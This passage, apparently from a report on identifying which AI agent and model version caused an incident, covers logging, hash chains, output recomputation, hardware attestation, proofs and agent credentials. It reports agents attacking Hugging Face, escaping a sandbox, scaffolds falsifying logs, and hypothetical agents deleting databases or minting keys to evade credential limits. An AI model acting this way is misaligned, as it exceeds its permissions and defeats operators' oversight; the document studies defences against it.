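The additional training produced new weights, so "Composer 2" is the right entry for the served model. But an investigator with only this name wouldn't know that Composer 2 might share a flaw in Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has the same base, so it might share the flaw too. Under OpenTelemetry, a customised model should have a more specific name than its base, but the list has no separate field for the base.

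### Why a name is not enough for a build

Operators usually identify an agent by a name and perhaps a version number. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, both are plain text that the application supplies, and nothing forces anyone to change them when the agent changes. Hill's *When your agent does something bad* gives the example of `support-agent-v2`. Three weeks after its release, someone changes the model and the system prompt and releases it again under the same name, so the logs mix two different agents.

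Hill proposes to calculate the identifier from the build itself:

build ID = hash(software image, scaffold, system prompt, model identifier, configuration)

The operator has to combine the parts in a fixed order and format, or the same build could get two IDs. Editing one line of the system prompt automatically produces a new ID. Log entries with the same ID came from the same build, because the chance of two builds accidentally sharing a modern hash is negligible.

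The hash can miss a change to a hosted model because it covers the model's identifier and not its weights. A build that requested `gemini-3.7-flash` would have kept its ID when Google replaced the model on 8 October. The operator therefore needs to log the served model next to the build ID for every call. Tool lists and memories that change during a run also need their own entries. The operator must also store the parts of each build, since nobody can recover a system prompt from its hash. Correcting a typo changes the ID as completely as replacing the model does, so a new ID is only a reason to check what changed.

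For systems with several agents, Hill also recommends recording which agent started which, and the exact prompt it passed on. An instruction an attacker planted in a document may be visible only in that prompt, and if the log omits the prompt, the subagent would appear to have acted on its own.

### Tracing one deletion

The hypothetical online shop whose customer database disappeared overnight can illustrate how the fields work together. Suppose its contractor has these records:

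| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Database log | 23:41:07, account `maintenance` deleted `customers` |
| Tool log | 23:41:06, tool call `call-81`, delete `customers`, trace `T-502` |
| Inference log | 23:41:02, trace `T-502`, run `worker-7`, output includes `call-81`, requested `small-latest`, served `small-2`, build `b94f`, response `R-77` |

The database log records only an account that all the agents share. The time and command identify the matching entry in the tool log, which contains a trace identifier. The scaffold attaches this identifier to every step of one job, so searching the inference log for `T-502` returns all the calls that the planner, the twelve workers and the reviewing model made that night. Only one of these calls has `call-81` in its output. The seventh worker made that call, and version `small-2` served it. The build ID identifies the stored system prompt, which allowed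 the deletion of "test" databases.

If the log omits the served model, the investigator can still find the right worker and the right call, but the log identifies the model only as `small-latest`. Developer A moved this alias from `small-1` to `small-2` that evening. If A's change notes give only the date, as Google's do, either version could have sent the command. The contractor can give A the response identifier `R-77` and ask which version served it, and A can answer if it still has the record. If A has deleted the record, the contractor can run the task again on both versions to see which is more likely to delete the database. The results would be evidence of what each version tends to do, but they could not establish which one was running at 23:41.

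With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the trail could break earlier because the inference log would not contain the model's output. Searching that log for `call-81` would find nothing, so the investigator would have to infer from the timing and structure of the trace which call had led to the deletion. This is easy if the worker made one call at a time but much harder if it made several at once.

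### How much to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component by default. They would store these with timestamps, location data, anonymised user and session identifiers, and an identifier for the model or component. For tools, they would also record what the agent tried to do, how it got access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after. They suggest a default storage period that investigators can have extended, and longer storage where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases from a user's account.

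To identify the version, investigators need little more than the names, identifiers, build ID and time of a call, which fit into a few lines and reveal little about the user. They need the prompts and outputs mainly to find out why the agent acted as it did or to reconstruct the incident. Storing the prompts and outputs accounts for most of the cost and nearly all of the privacy problem.

Full logs take up a lot of space partly because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with each call. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs add up to about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 are new. An operator can save most of this space by storing only the additions, as long as it also stores any summary that replaced part of the conversation.

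Providers usually keep content only briefly. OpenAI retains its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30-day retention from businesses that want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thirty days can be too short for an investigation. METR's last visit to OpenAI ended more than a month after the attack. If OpenAI had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, none of those METR needed would have been left by then.

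Under some customer contracts, the provider keeps no content. OpenAI promises eligible customers not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026), but concedes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. It is testing a system that looks for such patterns and, according to Axios, sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. That signal may reveal misuse, but it would not let an investigator read what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under these contracts, and hope that strict eligibility rules will prevent some misuse.

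Some options fall between logging full prompts and logging none of their content. OpenTelemetry recommends that operators of live systems store sensitive content separately, with its own access controls, and put only a reference to it in the log. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises organisations that can't store full prompts to keep a redacted version, or a hash together with the time, user and model. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a prompt recovered from elsewhere is the one the model received, but it is useless if no copy survives. It also protects short prompts poorly, because anyone with the log can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

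Anthropic already uses a similar technique to decide where to send a conversation after a fallback. For about an hour, it stores a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that served it, but not the text. A provider could add the response identifier to this kind of entry and keep it for months, so that it could tell a customer which version had answered. OpenAI's promise of zero retention covers prompts and responses, so it would not obviously rule this out. Customers with such a contract can also keep their own logs, which may be the only record of a call if the provider has deleted everything.

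## How can anyone check that the log is true?

A log entry that names `small-2` as the served model can be wrong for three reasons, each of which needs its own check. Someone may have edited the entry afterwards. The software that wrote it may have recorded something that never happened. Or the provider may have run different weights from the ones the name stands for.

### Was the record altered later?

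The simplest protection is to send each entry at once to storage that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions, under an account the agent can't use. An agent that takes over its own machine can then stop future entries but can't rewrite old ones. Whoever administers the storage might still be able to, so many designs add a hash chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this technique to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents, long before AI agents. Each record gets a hash that covers both the record and the hash before it:

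h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of text, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The table shows four records from the night the online shop lost its database, with made-up four-character hashes (real ones are much longer).

| Record | Stored hash | Recalculated after a change to record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner starts `worker-7` | 3a9f | 3a9f |
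| 2. `small-2` returns `call-81` | c07e | 51d2 |
| 3. Tool deletes `customers` | 88b4 | e6a0 |
| 4. `worker-7` reports that it has finished | 1fd5 | 0b93 |

Suppose someone changes `small-2` to `small-1` in record 2 and leaves the stored hashes alone. An investigator who recalculates the chain gets a hash for record 2 that differs from the stored one. That hash is used to calculate the hash for record 3, which is used in turn for record 4, so those no longer match their stored hashes either.

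Deleting record 4 produces no mismatch. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that was always short. Someone who controls the whole log can also change record 2 and recalculate every hash after it. The investigator can detect either change only by comparing the log with a copy of the last hash, 1fd5, that the culprit couldn't change.

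*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, therefore keeps its chain off the agent's machine and lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage. How often the operator does this matters. If the contractor publishes a hash every hour on the hour, someone could remove every record of the 23:41 deletion before midnight, and the next published hash would match the altered log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests publishing after every privileged action where the risk is high. The outside storage should also belong to someone other than the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires trust in the operator.

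Operators can use hash chains even when there are limits on how long they keep prompts. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers hashes of the sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content and still verify the chain.

### Was it true when written?

A hash chain can show that a log hasn't been changed since it was written, even if its entries were false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record, then made its scaffold write false entries. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the scaffold.

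Records can be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections from this or one other cause occurred in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked three AI models whether each record had been changed. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A human panel did worse than the first model, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

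An investigator can better check the scaffold's log by comparing it with records from components that the agent can't avoid or write to. A gateway between the scaffold and the model logs each request and reply. A tool server, or the system on which the tools run, logs what the tools actually did. An item that appears only in these outside records points to an omission from the scaffold's log, and an item that appears only in the scaffold's log points to a fabrication or a change.

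Dai and colleagues tested this on 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The search for fabrications and changes flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and the search for omissions flagged 15, all because SWE-agent had really dropped calls. In an earlier set, 37 of 115 unaltered records triggered an alarm. That number fell to one after the researchers added exemptions for text that scaffolds legitimately write themselves. An investigator working with an unfamiliar log format should therefore expect false alarms at first. The outside log took up at least 1.08 times as much space as the records checked against it.

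The gateway and the tool server detect different falsehoods. In another experiment, the scaffold changed a failed software test into a passed one before showing the result to the model. The gateway logged the false result because the model had received it. The log of running processes exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where a software test had failed. A log of this kind would be the natural way to check the false tool results that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts.

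A gateway records only what passes through it. Dai and colleagues closed every other route out of the sandbox, whereas OpenAI's agents had found a way to the internet through the package store. But an agent that escapes its sandbox usually still needs the model to choose its next step, so logs kept where the model runs can remain complete even when the log of actions has gaps.

A mismatch between the log and an outside record can have several causes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log contains three external emails and the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The log's signature can't show which of these happened, but a gateway entry that identified the sending program could.

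Zhao also proves that refuting a claim about all of an agent's actions takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated exception can refute the claim, but supporting it requires independent records in which any exception would have appeared. This is why METR could establish that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack but couldn't rule out a third model.

The provider may hold an independent copy of each model call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in their 84 runs, and each matched the gateway's log byte for byte. An operator would have needed the provider's help to forge the records of those calls. Comparing the copies doesn't help if the provider is wrong about which model it ran, because the gateway copies the model's name from the provider's response.

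### Recomputing the output

There is some reason to check the provider's word. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the outputs differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. An investigator who has the claimed weights can test a logged output more directly by running those weights on the logged prompt.

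Generating the answer again isn't a reliable check, because computers round when they add, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A graphics processor (GPU) adds millions of numbers in an order that depends on its type, its software and how many requests it handles at once. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In one experiment, a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, although its settings excluded random choice.

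Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, who cite this experiment, avoid the divergence by checking one token at a time:

1. The provider logs the prompt, the output, the sampling settings and the seed that fixed the random choices.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged output through the claimed weights in one pass. This gives a score ℓ for every possible token at every position, always following the text that was actually logged.
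3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random number g that the sampler added for each token, and calculates z = ℓ + T·g, where T is the temperature, the setting for how random the output is.
4. The token with the highest z is the one the verifier would have chosen. Its lead over the logged token is δ = z(verifier's token) − z(logged token), which is zero if the two agree.
5. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold taken from honest runs on different machines.

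If the logged token has a z of 8.29 and the verifier's preferred token has 8.31, rounding may explain the difference. If the logged token has a z of only 5.10, rounding probably doesn't explain it. The test caps very large gaps so that one outlier can't dominate the average.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The test covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. With 300 tokens, it distinguished the original weights almost perfectly from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs, the test could not reliably detect that the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

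These figures have two weaknesses for incident investigations. A command that deletes a database may be only 20 tokens long, so an investigator would have to test the whole run and assume that one model wrote all of it. The tests covered compressed weights and wrong sampling settings, but not neighbouring checkpoints of the same model, which may differ less.

A check needs fewer tokens if the provider also saves a trace of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation. *TOPLOC* (2025) encodes the largest of these in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in its own tests it detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold is poorly suited to detecting small changes such as compression. Their variant detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data. Neither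 version proves that the model generated the text, because someone with the weights could write any sentence, run it through the model and save genuine activations for it.

Recomputation could become an exact test if logs recorded a little more. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results by matching the GPU type, the software, the number format, the division of the model between GPUs and the number of requests processed together. This failed only for a few routines that handle compressed weights and add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is in service, so the provider would have to log only one extra number per step. *Vosti* (2026) instead fixes the order of additions, so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affects the result. One earlier system of that type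 reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya.

All these tests require the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to run them or give someone access. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise in which clients recompute parts of a proprietary model inside secure hardware without seeing the weights.

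OpenAI could still apply such a test to the Hugging Face transcripts, since it kept HPIM's encrypted weights. METR could choose some of the transcripts labelled HPIM, and OpenAI could run them through both HPIM and Sol. If nobody had saved the seeds, OpenAI would have to compare the probabilities the two models assign to the text. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this can take five to ten times as many tokens, but that would hardly matter because the transcripts contain millions. They also fooled this simpler measure by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model, so it is better at detecting mistakes than determined forgery.

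### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which model is running. Some processors and GPUs can isolate a program so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software as it starts and signs the measurement with a key traceable to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one before sending a request.

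According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the processor's report covers the software present at start-up, and the GPU's report confirms a genuine NVIDIA chip in its protected mode. Neither report automatically identifies the weights. To identify the version, the software covered by the processor's report also has to hash the weights when it loads them and include that hash in a signed report. If it then signs each response with a key that never leaves the protected area, an investigator who has the hash can connect a log entry to those weights without having the weights themselves.

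Attestation adds little overhead, below 7% for most requests on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs according to Zhou and colleagues. But the investigator has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. It would therefore cover only part of a service such as Claude, which runs on several kinds of hardware. The provider also has to switch attestation on before the incident.

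### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust either the provider or the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each response, it then proves that y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the model with the committed weights W produces the output y from the prompt x and the random seed r. To do this, the provider records and commits to every intermediate number, and shows that these numbers satisfy the equations that define the model. The verifier tests random combinations of the equations, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. A proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

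*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one such system, which takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it. Proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for open-weight models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights.

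| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB |

The rows are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the single token that follows a stretch of text.

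Most of these systems also prove a different calculation from the one providers normally run. They need whole numbers with exactly defined rounding, so Sable replaces the model with an integer version. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. A provider that wants to prove its outputs this way must serve the integer version from the start, because it can't use the method after an incident to prove an output of the ordinary model.

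Song's FlashProve-Next works with the ordinary calculation and checks a random sample of it, so some changes can go undetected. With the default tolerance for such changes, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The check is adequate for catching a company that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, but not for attributing a 20-token delete command in a 1,000-token response, because the command is only 2% of the response. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still miss the command.

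The customer can't introduce any of these protections alone. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted models and found that every cryptographic or hardware mechanism needed the provider's cooperation.

### What a perfect proof leaves out

Even if developer A could prove that `small-2` turned the logged prompt into `call-81`, the proof would not show when this happened, because A could run the same prompt again later and prove that result. A random number that the customer sends with each request, or a hash published at the time, would rule out a later run. Proofs for all the logged calls would still not show that the log contains every call.

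The proof doesn't cover the scaffold either. The formula begins with a finished prompt and ends with text, so it leaves out the software that assembled the prompt and the software that received `call-81` and deleted the database. Song explicitly states that FlashProve-Next doesn't guarantee that tool results are true. If the worker had received a tool result describing `customers` as an old test copy, the proof would be equally valid.

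The proof establishes only that these weights, given this prompt and seed, produce this command. It contains no reason for the deletion. The account that paid for the call is not part of the calculation either, so the contractor and a thief with the contractor's key would get the same proof.

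## What do API keys and agent credentials prove?

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to an account. Software sends the key with every request, and the service looks it up to decide whom to bill and what to allow. Anyone who has a copy can use the key. *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says static API keys "do not prove identity". A key in a log therefore shows that the caller had the key and that the service accepted it. The account holder is the most likely caller, but the log entry would be the same if someone had stolen the key.

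Most agents need more than one key. The scaffold sends one to the model's provider in a request that also names a model, so the provider can connect the key with the version that answered. It sends others to the services where the agent acts, such as a file store or a mail system. Requests to those services don't need to mention a model, and the services' logs usually contain only the key.

Operators can scope a key, which means limiting its use to one agent, one task, one model, certain tools and a set period of time. They do this mainly for security, but each limit also rules out some explanations of an incident. For example, if a newsletter agent's key can only read the customer list, whoever deleted the list used another credential.

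The limit to one model is the hardest to enforce. A model provider can refuse a key's requests for any other model, but a file store has no way to check which model an agent is running on. For the file store's keys, the limit exists only in the operator's register, where an entry might assign the key to an agent running on `small-2`. That entry becomes wrong if the agent requests the model by an alias that is later pointed to another version, or if a safety classifier passes a request to an older model. A key identifies the version only if the operator binds it to one fixed version and prevents substitutions, or if an investigator can match the key's use to an entry in the inference log.

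### One deleted file, two kinds of credential

Suppose the online shop has two agents working in the same file store. An archiver, running on `small-2` from developer A, clears out old files. A writer, running on `prose-4` from developer B, drafts product descriptions. Both use the key `k-shop`. At 14:02:10 the price list, `prices.csv`, disappears. The only relevant line in the file store's log shows that `k-shop` deleted it.

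Either agent could have made the deletion, and so could anyone at the shop who had copied the key. The investigator can tell who did it from the inference log if it contains the models' outputs and only one model requested the deletion. If the shop didn't log outputs, the investigator has only the times of the calls, which don't favour either model because both agents had called their models in the three seconds before the deletion. The shop also can't stop the agent responsible without stopping the other, because revoking the key disconnects both.

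Now suppose the shop had set up an issuer, a service that gives each run its own short-lived credential and records the details:

| Credential | Run | Registered version | Permission | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `c-311` | `archiver-52` | `small-2` | Move and delete files | 14:00–14:15 |
| `c-312` | `writer-9` | `prose-4` | Read files, save drafts | 14:01–14:16 |

This time the file store's log shows that `c-311` deleted the price list. The issuer's record links `c-311` to `archiver-52` and `small-2`, and also shows that the writer's credential didn't permit deletions. The investigator should still look up the run in the inference log, because the issuer registered the version at 14:00 and the scaffold could have switched models before 14:02.

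Someone could also have stolen `c-311` and used it before it expired. NIST recommends a protection called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the scaffold holds a private key and signs each request with it. The file store accepts the credential only with a matching signature, so a thief who finds the credential in a log can't use it. An intruder on the agent's machine may still be able to make the scaffold sign requests.

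The issuer must also check that the program asking for a credential is the archiver. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest SPIFFE, a framework that gives cryptographic identities to workloads (running software). Its companion program SPIRE checks properties of the machine and the process before it issues an identity, so nobody has to store a permanent password in the agent's settings. These checks cover the software on the machine, so an archiver that uses a hosted model can keep the same workload identity when the provider changes the weights.

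*AI-Auth*, a March 2026 draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, applies this approach to agents. In the draft, a credential cryptographically ties an agent's identifier to its attributes. An operator could include the model version among these attributes, but would then have to issue a new credential whenever the version changed.

### When one agent calls another

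Suppose Maria, who works for the shop's contractor, starts a planner, and the planner gives a job to `worker-7`. If the planner hands over its own credential, the file store will log the worker's actions as the planner's. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, offers a way to keep them apart. An OAuth authorisation server issues tokens, which are credentials that state what the holder may do. In 2020 Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined how a program can trade one token for another:

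1. The worker sends the server the token it received from the planner, which represents Maria, and a second token that identifies the worker itself.
2. The server checks both. Maria's token can list who may act for her, and the server can refuse anyone else.
3. The server issues a new token that names Maria and the worker, and can also keep the planner's name.
4. The worker presents the new token to the file store, which can log all the names.

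The relevant part of the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "worker-7",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` is the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` names the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it names the previous one. Leaving out the worker's own token in step 1 produces impersonation instead of delegation, according to Descope, a company that sells login software. The new token then names only Maria, so the file store's log would make it look as if she had deleted the file herself.

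Even systems that record delegation do so inconsistently. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft dated 30 April, that existing standards have no common way to represent the actor across token types. The draft would make every token distinguish the registered software, the person who gave permission and the actor using it. An investigator could then follow a chain of delegation across several companies without learning each one's own conventions. The chain would lead to an agent, but none of these three fields contains the model version, so the investigator would still need the inference log to identify it.

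A delegation chain records only who gave permission to whom. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through messages. When an agent reads a message and acts on it with its own credential, it doesn't exchange any tokens, so the chain doesn't record the sender's influence.

### Signed requests to websites

The owner of a public website has no access to the shop's issuer or its authorisation server. A visiting program normally describes itself in a line of text called the user agent, which anyone can forge. Web Bot Auth, a set of draft standards, replaces this claim with a signature. The operator creates a pair of keys, publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on its website, and has its agent sign parts of each request with the private one. The visited site gets the directory's location from the request's `Signature-Agent` header, fetches the public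 key and checks the signature.

The standard was still a draft in September 2026. An IETF working group's version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), had replaced Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in August.

In the case that Chocron and colleagues describe, where a price-checking agent overwhelms a web service, a signature would let the service identify the agent's operator. The reference page *Web Bot Auth* describes the purpose as proving "which operator it belongs to". An operator can sign the requests of ten different models with one key, so a signature may not identify the model. An IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a public card with the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. An operator could publish a separate key for each agent, which would narrow the search for the model. But an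 agent doing something forbidden can leave its requests unsigned, and an unsigned request could come from almost anyone.

### Proposals for agent IDs

All these credentials have a local meaning. The file store's key and the mail system's key are unrelated strings, and nothing in either log shows that the same agent used both. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID that an agent would present to every service. It would belong to an instance, roughly one chat session, and have two parts:

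`system_identifier:instance_identifier`

The system identifier is the part of the ID that could identify the model version, because it is the same for all instances of a system and should change whenever the underlying model changes. The ID would also contain or link to other information, such as the system's documentation, known incidents, and the IDs of instances that started this one or that it started. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several others to make scam calls, possibly through different companies. The telephone service records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police might also find them by tracing IP addresses, so in this example the IDs mainly save time.

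Like a registered version, a system identifier may not show which model produced an action if the model changes during a session. Chan and colleagues mention that future identifiers might refer to an instance during a particular interval, which would help when a system falls back to another model for only part of a conversation. The linked documentation can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card, the document describing the model, since the initial release.

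*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these identifiers to the process numbers an operating system uses to monitor or restrict individual programs. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. An October 2026 proposal, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), distinguishes unique identifiers from partial ones, which only narrow down the candidates. By this definition, a model version is a partial identifier, since thousands of agents can share it.

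NIST has made more progress describing the problem than demonstrating a solution. In NIST's concept paper, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should be fixed or change with each task. They proposed a project to link each agent's actions to its identity in logs, but only within organisations. The project would not cover agents from untrusted outside sources until a later stage, so it would at first do little for a victim such as Hugging Face. In March the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, warned NIST that people expect finer detail from identity systems than those systems yet provide.

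NIST published its final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September (NIST, 2026). A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and three colleagues, followed on 27 October. The notice for Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reports more than 600 responses to the concept paper and still calls the project "planned". In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing their own agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

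### Shared, borrowed, stolen and self-made credentials

Many attribution failures happen without an attacker. Hill describes ten agents that share one service account (an account meant for software), so the log lists every action under the same name. Giving each agent its own account doesn't fully solve this, because an old and a new build of the same agent may log in under one name. Hill recommends recording six facts with every action: who is accountable for the agent, who maintains it, which customer it was serving, its build, its run, and its place in the chain of calls. Hill thinks most systems record one or two of these.

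Agents also work under people's accounts, especially coding agents on a developer's laptop. An employee may then be blamed for a command the agent issued, or may blame the agent for deleting a file that the employee deleted. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold people to actions they deny. Companies can forbid staff to let agents use their accounts, but have little control over customers who give an agent their password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is working on separate credentials for such agents that would be tied to the user's identity. NIST describes this work as early-stage.

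When someone uses a stolen credential, the log records the wrong name, even if everything else in it is correct. Stolen credentials helped identify the attackers of Hugging Face, but only because OpenAI found the credentials among its agents' files. A credential can also mislead when nobody has stolen it. Enterprise Security Tech reports on security guidance that describes compromised agents approving payments or changing contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. In these cases, the log identifies the right agent but doesn't show that an outsider is directing it.

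An agent can also acquire credentials that nobody meant it to have. NIST mentions agents that find orphaned credentials, which still work although their owners have stopped using them, and agents that ask the user for a password through a feature meant for clarifying questions. An agent with enough permissions can also create new keys. Suppose `archiver-52` had used `c-311` to create a key called `k-new`, then used that key to delete the price list. The file store would log a valid key with no run attached to it. To trace the deletion to the archiver, the investigator would need a record of which credential had requested `k-new`, kept where the archiver couldn't change it. The 15-minute limit on `c-311` would offer little protection if `k-new` lasted a year. An issuer can stop agents from getting around the limit this way by not letting them create keys, or by making every new key expire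 with the one that requested it.

### Burden, privacy and honesty

Issuing a credential for every run takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists cost and integration with existing systems among the obstacles to agent IDs. A company can automate most of this, but people who run agents on their own computers may not be able to, and Chan and colleagues worry that services requiring IDs would lock them out. They suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made security certificates easy for small websites to obtain. They also recommend only limited trials, focused on activities such as large payments and contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. If people are instead asked to approve each action, NIST expects those who receive too many requests to click "allow" without reading them.

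The privacy objection is harder to answer. If an agent presents the same identifier everywhere, companies can combine their records of it, much as advertisers do with cookies, even if the identifier is random and reveals nothing by itself. The combined records would give a detailed profile of someone whose agent handles their shopping, travel and correspondence. The deployer's list of which user has which ID would also attract thieves and governments. Chan and colleagues' main answer is selective disclosure, in which a shop might learn that an agent has a valid ID while only the authorities could learn the user's name. They admit that it is difficult to stop recipients from passing the information on. Per-run credentials reduce tracking because the identifier changes with every run, but they make it harder to recognise an agent that repeatedly causes trouble, unless the operator shares its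 records.

The credentials still depend on the operator's honesty. The operator of the shop's agents could register `small-2` for a run that used `small-1`, and every signature and token would still be valid. Chan and colleagues say that a verifiable ID can be inaccurate, and suggest regular audits. An investigator can also check the registered version against the model provider's records or a hardware-attested hash of the weights, but neither source is available when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own ordinary servers.

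If IDs become widespread, a false one could do more damage because people would be more inclined to believe it. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and that the person accused might lack the money or expertise to show what was wrong with the system. They therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID alone as conclusive.

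## Can a watermark show which version produced an output?

Logs and credentials help only investigators who can get them. When someone copies an agent's text into an email or a report, the text loses its link to those records. A watermark stays in the copied text because the generating software adds it by slightly changing which words it chooses.

### How a token watermark works

Most text watermarks work on tokens, which a model produces one at a time. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, trace the basic scheme to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who published it in 2023:

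1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding text. It uses the result to split the model's vocabulary into a favoured part, which makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, and the rest. The split looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software slightly raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens and then picks a token as usual. If several words would do, a favoured one is now more likely. If only one word fits, the model will almost always still use it.
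3. A detector with the same key recreates the splits along the finished text and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the model's weights.

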